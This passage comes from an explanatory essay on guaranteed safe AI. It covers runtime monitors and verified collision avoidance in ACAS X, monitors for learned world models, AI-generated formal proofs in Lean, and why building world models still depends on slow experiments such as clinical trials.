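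A pump that delivered 12 litres a second from the start would fail this test within a second, when the tank was nearly empty and there was plenty of time to close the valve. Suppose instead that the pump speeds up to that rate when the tank holds 940 litres. The next reading is 952, the monitor triggers the fallback, and another 120 litres arrive while the valve closes. The monitor detects the error immediately, but the tank still overflows by 72 litres because the fallback relied on the same assumption about the pump's flow rate that had just failed.

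Real sensors are also inexact, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to handle them. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by a litre either way, a pump within its limit of 5 litres a second can appear to add 7 litres in a second, so the monitor has to tolerate 7. A pump that delivers 6.5 litres a second could then pass test after test. Comparing readings ten seconds apart would expose it, because it would add 65 litres, well above the 52 allowed by the pump's limit and the gauge's error.

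### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The most thorough test of these ideas on an industrial system used ACAS X, which the American aviation regulator developed to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot a vertical instruction, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more". The aim is to keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. ACAS X chooses instructions using a huge table of scores calculated from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

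The table was too big to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out the positions and speeds from which each instruction, if followed, is certain to prevent a near-collision. They proved this for a model in which the other aircraft flies in a straight line, then compared the result with the table's choice at each of its 648.6 billion points.

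Because the model makes cautious assumptions about pilots, an instruction must come earlier to be provably safe. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, and one pilot hears "climb at 1,500 feet a minute". The model assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, g, or more. If she reacts at once, she is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds. If she first flies level for 5 seconds, she needs 10.6 seconds. But the model also lets her accelerate up or down at as much as g/3 before she reacts. If she accelerates downwards at g/3 for those 5 seconds, she needs about 30 seconds in all, so the instruction is provably safe only if it comes that long before the aircraft meet.

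Assuming a 3-second delay, Jeannin and colleagues found 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's choice wasn't provably safe but another instruction was. (The other 97.7% include points where no instruction was safe.) In one case, the pilot's aircraft was climbing and the other was descending from 1,200 feet above it. Without an instruction, they would have passed each other's height well before they met. ACAS X issued "do not climb", and a pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off into the other's path about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers then worked to improve. They had independently found very similar behaviour in their own simulations.

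Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms. The model assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) added one follow-up instruction to the model. This tightened the bounds without making them less safe, and the number of counterexamples fell below a billion under every set of assumptions they tried.

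The same study shows what wider assumptions cost. These are the results when the pilot takes 5 seconds to react to the first instruction.

| Largest acceleration before the pilot reacts | Counterexamples | Points with no provably safe instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 32 million | 11.6 billion |
| g/6 | 165 million | 12.2 billion |
| g/3 | 545 million | 13.1 billion |
| g/2 | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

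Allowing for more extreme maneuvers multiplies the number of alarms by 28, though Jeannin and colleagues suspect that g/2 is unrealistic. Even in the last row, about 98% of the points have at least one provably safe instruction, so the bounds are far from vacuous for this narrow problem.

The comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it checked the table's own points but not the values that ACAS X calculates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

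Another limit was the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed it in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre in the worst possible way, and proved that from certain positions the first pilot can always avoid a near-collision. They still had to limit the other aircraft's acceleration. Leaving its motion unrestricted would have made the bound vacuous, because nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is more agile in every respect.

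All these models also assume that the pilot obeys the collision-avoidance system. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew instead followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction.

### When a learned model is wrong

Aircraft move according to equations that fit on a page, but a robot that works from camera images often has only a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Errors in such a model tend to be worse than their average suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

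A common precaution is to train several networks and distrust them when they disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* how this can fail. They trained a model of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks were all wrong but still agreed with each other, and the car crashed.

Their own method compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. The network summarizes each scene as a list of numbers, and the error is the distance between the predicted list and the observed one. The method uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction. The radius grows after large errors, up to a fixed maximum, and shrinks after small ones. The method assesses safety by the worst scene within that radius and switches to a cautious backup policy if that scene looks too dangerous. In the slippery zone,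 the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the car steered away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested their method on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded attempts, including failed ones, to see which failures each method would have prevented. When the model received out-of-date images, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. In simulation, the extra caution made the arm leave its task unfinished more often. When the model's timing was off, one rival had fewer failures than their method, but largely by stalling.

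The method's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often accidents happen. With the settings for the simulated arm, and if new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, then with 95% probability the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of steps over a run of 100 steps, and at most 32% over 1,000. These bounds are too loose to certify a robot, and Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal safety guarantee. The evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

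### What monitors miss

A flow meter on the inlet pipe would not register rain falling through the tank's open hatch, though a level gauge would. Neither would detect a chemical in the water. To choose the right sensors, an engineer has to think of ways the model might be wrong, and she may overlook the same things she left out of the model.

Even an error that the sensors do register can move too fast. A monitor prevents harm only if

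time to detect + time to respond < time until harm.

In the Iberian blackout, five seconds passed between the disconnection near Badajoz and the loss of the last alternating-current lines to France. Automatic devices can act within that time, but an operator can't diagnose the problem and switch on a reactor. The system also needs a safe state to fall back to. Stopping is safe for a tank that is being filled but not for an aircraft in flight, and shutting down a hospital or a power grid may be the harm that the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

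Monitors help least when a single action does irreversible damage. If a laboratory releases a virus, later finding it in patients shows that the model was wrong but can't undo the release. The bound for the drone stayed at 0.2 metres because a controller corrected the drone's course at every step. An irreversible action can't be corrected this way, so the bound has to be true and tight before anyone acts.

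## Can AI make world models as cheap as proofs?

Proving a true and tight bound before anyone acts requires a good model, and building one for a power grid or a cell takes years of expert work. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope that AI will soon do most of that work, and Safeguarded AI changed course partly because general-purpose AI models were improving so fast. The remaining dispute is whether AI can make world models as easy to produce as it has made proofs. An AI can try again when a checker rejects its proof, but a mistake in its model of a cell may not show until somebody grows the cells and measures them.

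### Where a checker exists

The most famous recent proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community reported that by the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it. The checkers worked from an exported copy with no runnable code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

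Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems were word for word the same, so he only had to rerun the checks. Six kernels accepted the short version in five hours. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from the 1990s took months of painstaking work to verify.

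According to a Quanta report summarized in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge guided Claude for months to find the proof, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt. Checking the proof also didn't explain it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. But nobody had to wait for an explanation or collect any data to know that the theorem was true, and the same was true of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier.

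Software has begun to benefit too. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying the seL4 kernel alone had taken 20 person-years. The new proofs are so long that nobody is going to read them. Published counts range from 180 million lines, in Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), to a billion, in Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

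These proofs depend on a world model, though an unusually convenient one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries. If the processor and the Linux operating system behave as modelled, each program exits normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input under 64 megabytes. The processor is a RISC-V chip, whose instructions people had already defined in a published standard. The same library compiled for another kind of chip is a different program and needs its own proof.

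Proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

### Why more attempts don't help

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's invented steps do no harm in a proof. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 is correct. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is

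1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

and the checker has thrown out all the others.

Suppose an AI writes 5,000 models of a cell, of which 5 are right, and the modeller tests them against one set of measurements. Every right model fits the measurements, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of fitting by luck. About 250 wrong models then fit along with the 5 right ones, so only about 2% of the models that fit are right. If the AI writes 50,000 models instead, 50 right ones and about 2,500 wrong ones fit, so the extra computing doesn't raise the share that are right.

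A second, independent set of measurements would leave about 12 of the original 250 wrong models, and a third would probably leave one or none. This assumes that each wrong model has an independent 5% chance of passing each time, which is optimistic because models often share a mistake and then pass or fail together. Some errors, like the one in the groundwater model, would survive any number of measurements of the same kind.

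### Which steps resemble proof

Some of the work of building a world model is mathematics, and there AI should help as much as it has elsewhere.

| Step | How people can test an attempt |
|---|---|
| Deriving what follows from the assumptions | Run a proof checker |
| Looking for contradictions among the assumptions | Run a proof checker |
| Joining submodels | Prove that each one guarantees what the next one assumes |
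| Estimating parameters | Measure the system |
| Finding missing mechanisms | Observe the system, preferably in new conditions |
| Confirming that the equipment on site matches the model | Inspect it |

If a model's assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them. Suppose one part of the tank's model allows the pump at most 5 litres a second and another part, written by a different team, requires at least 8. An AI could then prove that the tank never overflows, and the checker would accept the proof. A sensible team would therefore also ask the AI for one situation that satisfies all the assumptions. In the original model, an empty tank with a closed valve satisfies them. A checker can confirm this, but the example shows only that the assumptions could all be true together.

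Joining submodels partly involves bookkeeping, such as checking units, that programs do much better than people. If one model's output is at most 300 litres a minute and the next model's input must be at most 5 litres a second, the two are compatible, since 300 ÷ 60 = 5. Someone who forgot the units would think the limits conflicted or, worse, could miss a real conflict in another case.

When the system is itself software, AI can already do most of the steps in the table. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude write a formal model of one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Claude could read the whole system, and a program can run a model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results in seconds. A physical system such as a pumping station has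 no source code to read, and its drawings may be out of date. Tolmach and Klaus add that the exercise did not establish that the rest of the code was correct, but it is still the closest thing so far to a low-effort world model of something people use.

### An error in a physics paper

Physicists have begun to formalize their derivations in Lean. Contributors to Physlib, their largest library, choose a starting point, as they would in an ordinary paper, and prove what follows. They don't try to reduce physics to a few axioms, though someone may later derive a starting point from something more basic.

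In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard result to the library and found that it was false. The model has two Higgs fields of a certain type, whereas the accepted theory has one. Its potential assigns an energy to each combination of field values, and physicists call it stable if the energy can't fall without limit. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a supposedly necessary and sufficient condition for stability, but the condition turned out to be only necessary.

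A simplified form of Tooby-Smith's counterexample shows what went wrong. Let r measure the overall size of the fields and let t be a small angle that describes their direction. In one family of directions, the energy is roughly

V = −rt + r²t⁴ ÷ 4.

At t = 0 the energy is 0 whatever r is. At t = 0.1 it falls to a minimum of about −100 at r = 2,000, then rises. At t = 0.01 the minimum is about −10,000. In general the minimum is −1 ÷ t², so the energy has a minimum in each direction but no minimum overall. The 2006 condition amounted to checking each direction separately.

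The error is unlikely to change much else in physics. It affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler notion of stability that it doesn't affect. But it worries Tooby-Smith because he had picked this paper as one that looked easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong, and it was one of the first research papers anyone had tried to formalize. One case can't establish how common such errors are.

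Tooby-Smith made little use of AI, so his result is mainly due to the proof checker. AI could now repeat the exercise on many more papers, which would remove a source of error from world models built on published physics. But these checks would not show whether nature has a second Higgs field. He labels every item in his paper as an input or a result, and the model's fields and its formula for the energy are inputs, which physicists have to test with particle colliders.

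### Good predictions without the right law

Perhaps an AI could learn a system's laws without starting from equations, by predicting what the system does next. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

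Newton's law of gravitation makes the force between two bodies proportional to

m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had picked this up, the researchers trained it further to output the forces, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers. They tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsense. In one of them, the force depended on one of the masses and not on the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had the planets' true masses, positions and velocities to work with.

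For an astronomer who only wants to know where a planet will be next month, this hardly matters. It matters when something changes. Take a planet on a circular orbit around a sun of mass M, with v² = GM ÷ r, where v is its speed and G is a constant. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the speed needed to escape would satisfy

v² = 2 × G × (M ÷ 2) ÷ r = GM ÷ r,

which is exactly the speed the planet already has. It would leave and never come back. A program that had learned only to continue ellipses would keep it going round. Safety questions are often of this second type, because they ask what will happen after an action that nobody has taken before.

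Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a similar network to learn the forces. They gave it exact coordinates instead of chopping space into thousands of separate bins, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't snowball. The decisive change was to let it see only the last two positions. That is all Newton's mechanics needs, because over a short time step h,

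next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration.

The network's internal activity encoded the forces almost perfectly when the network was given two positions, but with a hundred it encoded the shape of the ellipse instead, and the forces only roughly.

This kind of network can therefore learn Newton's law, which weakens the pessimistic reading of Vafa's result. But the network with the long memory made better predictions, since fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Choosing the more accurate network would have meant choosing the one without the law. Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they knew Newton's mechanics, and they admit that their method of inspecting the network requires knowing what to look for. The assumption that the future depends only on the recent past is general enough to try where nobody knows the laws yet,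 though researchers would still need a way to tell whether it had worked.

Both studies used small networks trained from scratch. A current language model can write out Newton's law because its training data included the law. That helps with modeling grids and pumps, where the laws are in textbooks, but much less with modeling a protein whose function nobody has discovered.

### Waiting for the world

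In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent ran the whole time, that adds up to more than two years of searching. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes a biologist who considers the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he doesn't allege deliberate copying. CNN also reports that nobody knew in early October what the system does. The databases contained its sequences but not its function, which biologists have to learn by putting the enzymes into cells or test tubes and seeing what happens.

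Medicine is slower still. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

Much of that time has nothing to do with how clever anyone is. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is

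n = 16 × s² ÷ d²,

where d is the average benefit the trial should be able to detect and s measures how much patients vary. If patients vary by 300 units and the benefit is 100, each half needs 144 patients. If the benefit is only 50, it needs 576. An AI that designed a drug twice as good would therefore cut the trial to a quarter of the size, which is a large saving. It wouldn't shorten the time for which doctors have to follow each patient.

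Testing for rare failures takes even more time or money. The tank's engineer needed about 30,000 test fillings, which would take nearly three and a half years at one an hour. Running 30 identical tanks at once would cut that to six weeks, so spending money can sometimes save time, but nobody can build copies of an economy to test.

### Choosing better experiments

Optimists answer part of this well by pointing out that people waste a lot of experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 valves along a pipe is leaking, and an engineer can test any stretch of pipe for a leak. If she tests the valves one at a time, she may need over a thousand tests. If she tests half the remaining pipe each time, she needs ten. An AI that chooses tests well could learn much more from the same number of experiments.

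There is direct evidence that AI is becoming good at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, at least in AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in that field. Claude decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its work with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

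If a research project takes one year of thinking and four years of experiments, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would save one year. An AI that needed 2.3 times fewer experiments would cut the four years to about 1.7. If the TasteVal result carried over to biology, it would therefore save such a project more time than any gain in thinking speed. Nobody knows yet whether it does. The eight problems involved experiments that run on a computer, which an AI can start at once and repeat exactly, while experiments on cells take longer to start and are harder to repeat exactly.

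Even the most intelligent strategy needs some minimum number of tests. Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 cases, so they can't guarantee finding one leaking valve among more than 512. A Phase 3 trial is already close to such a minimum, because it is a single experiment that has to be large and run its course.

Power grid models are easier to test because the grid's instruments already record every disturbance. After the 1996 blackout, engineers made five changes to their model. An AI could try thousands of changes overnight, but it would still have to wait for another disturbance to test the revised model.
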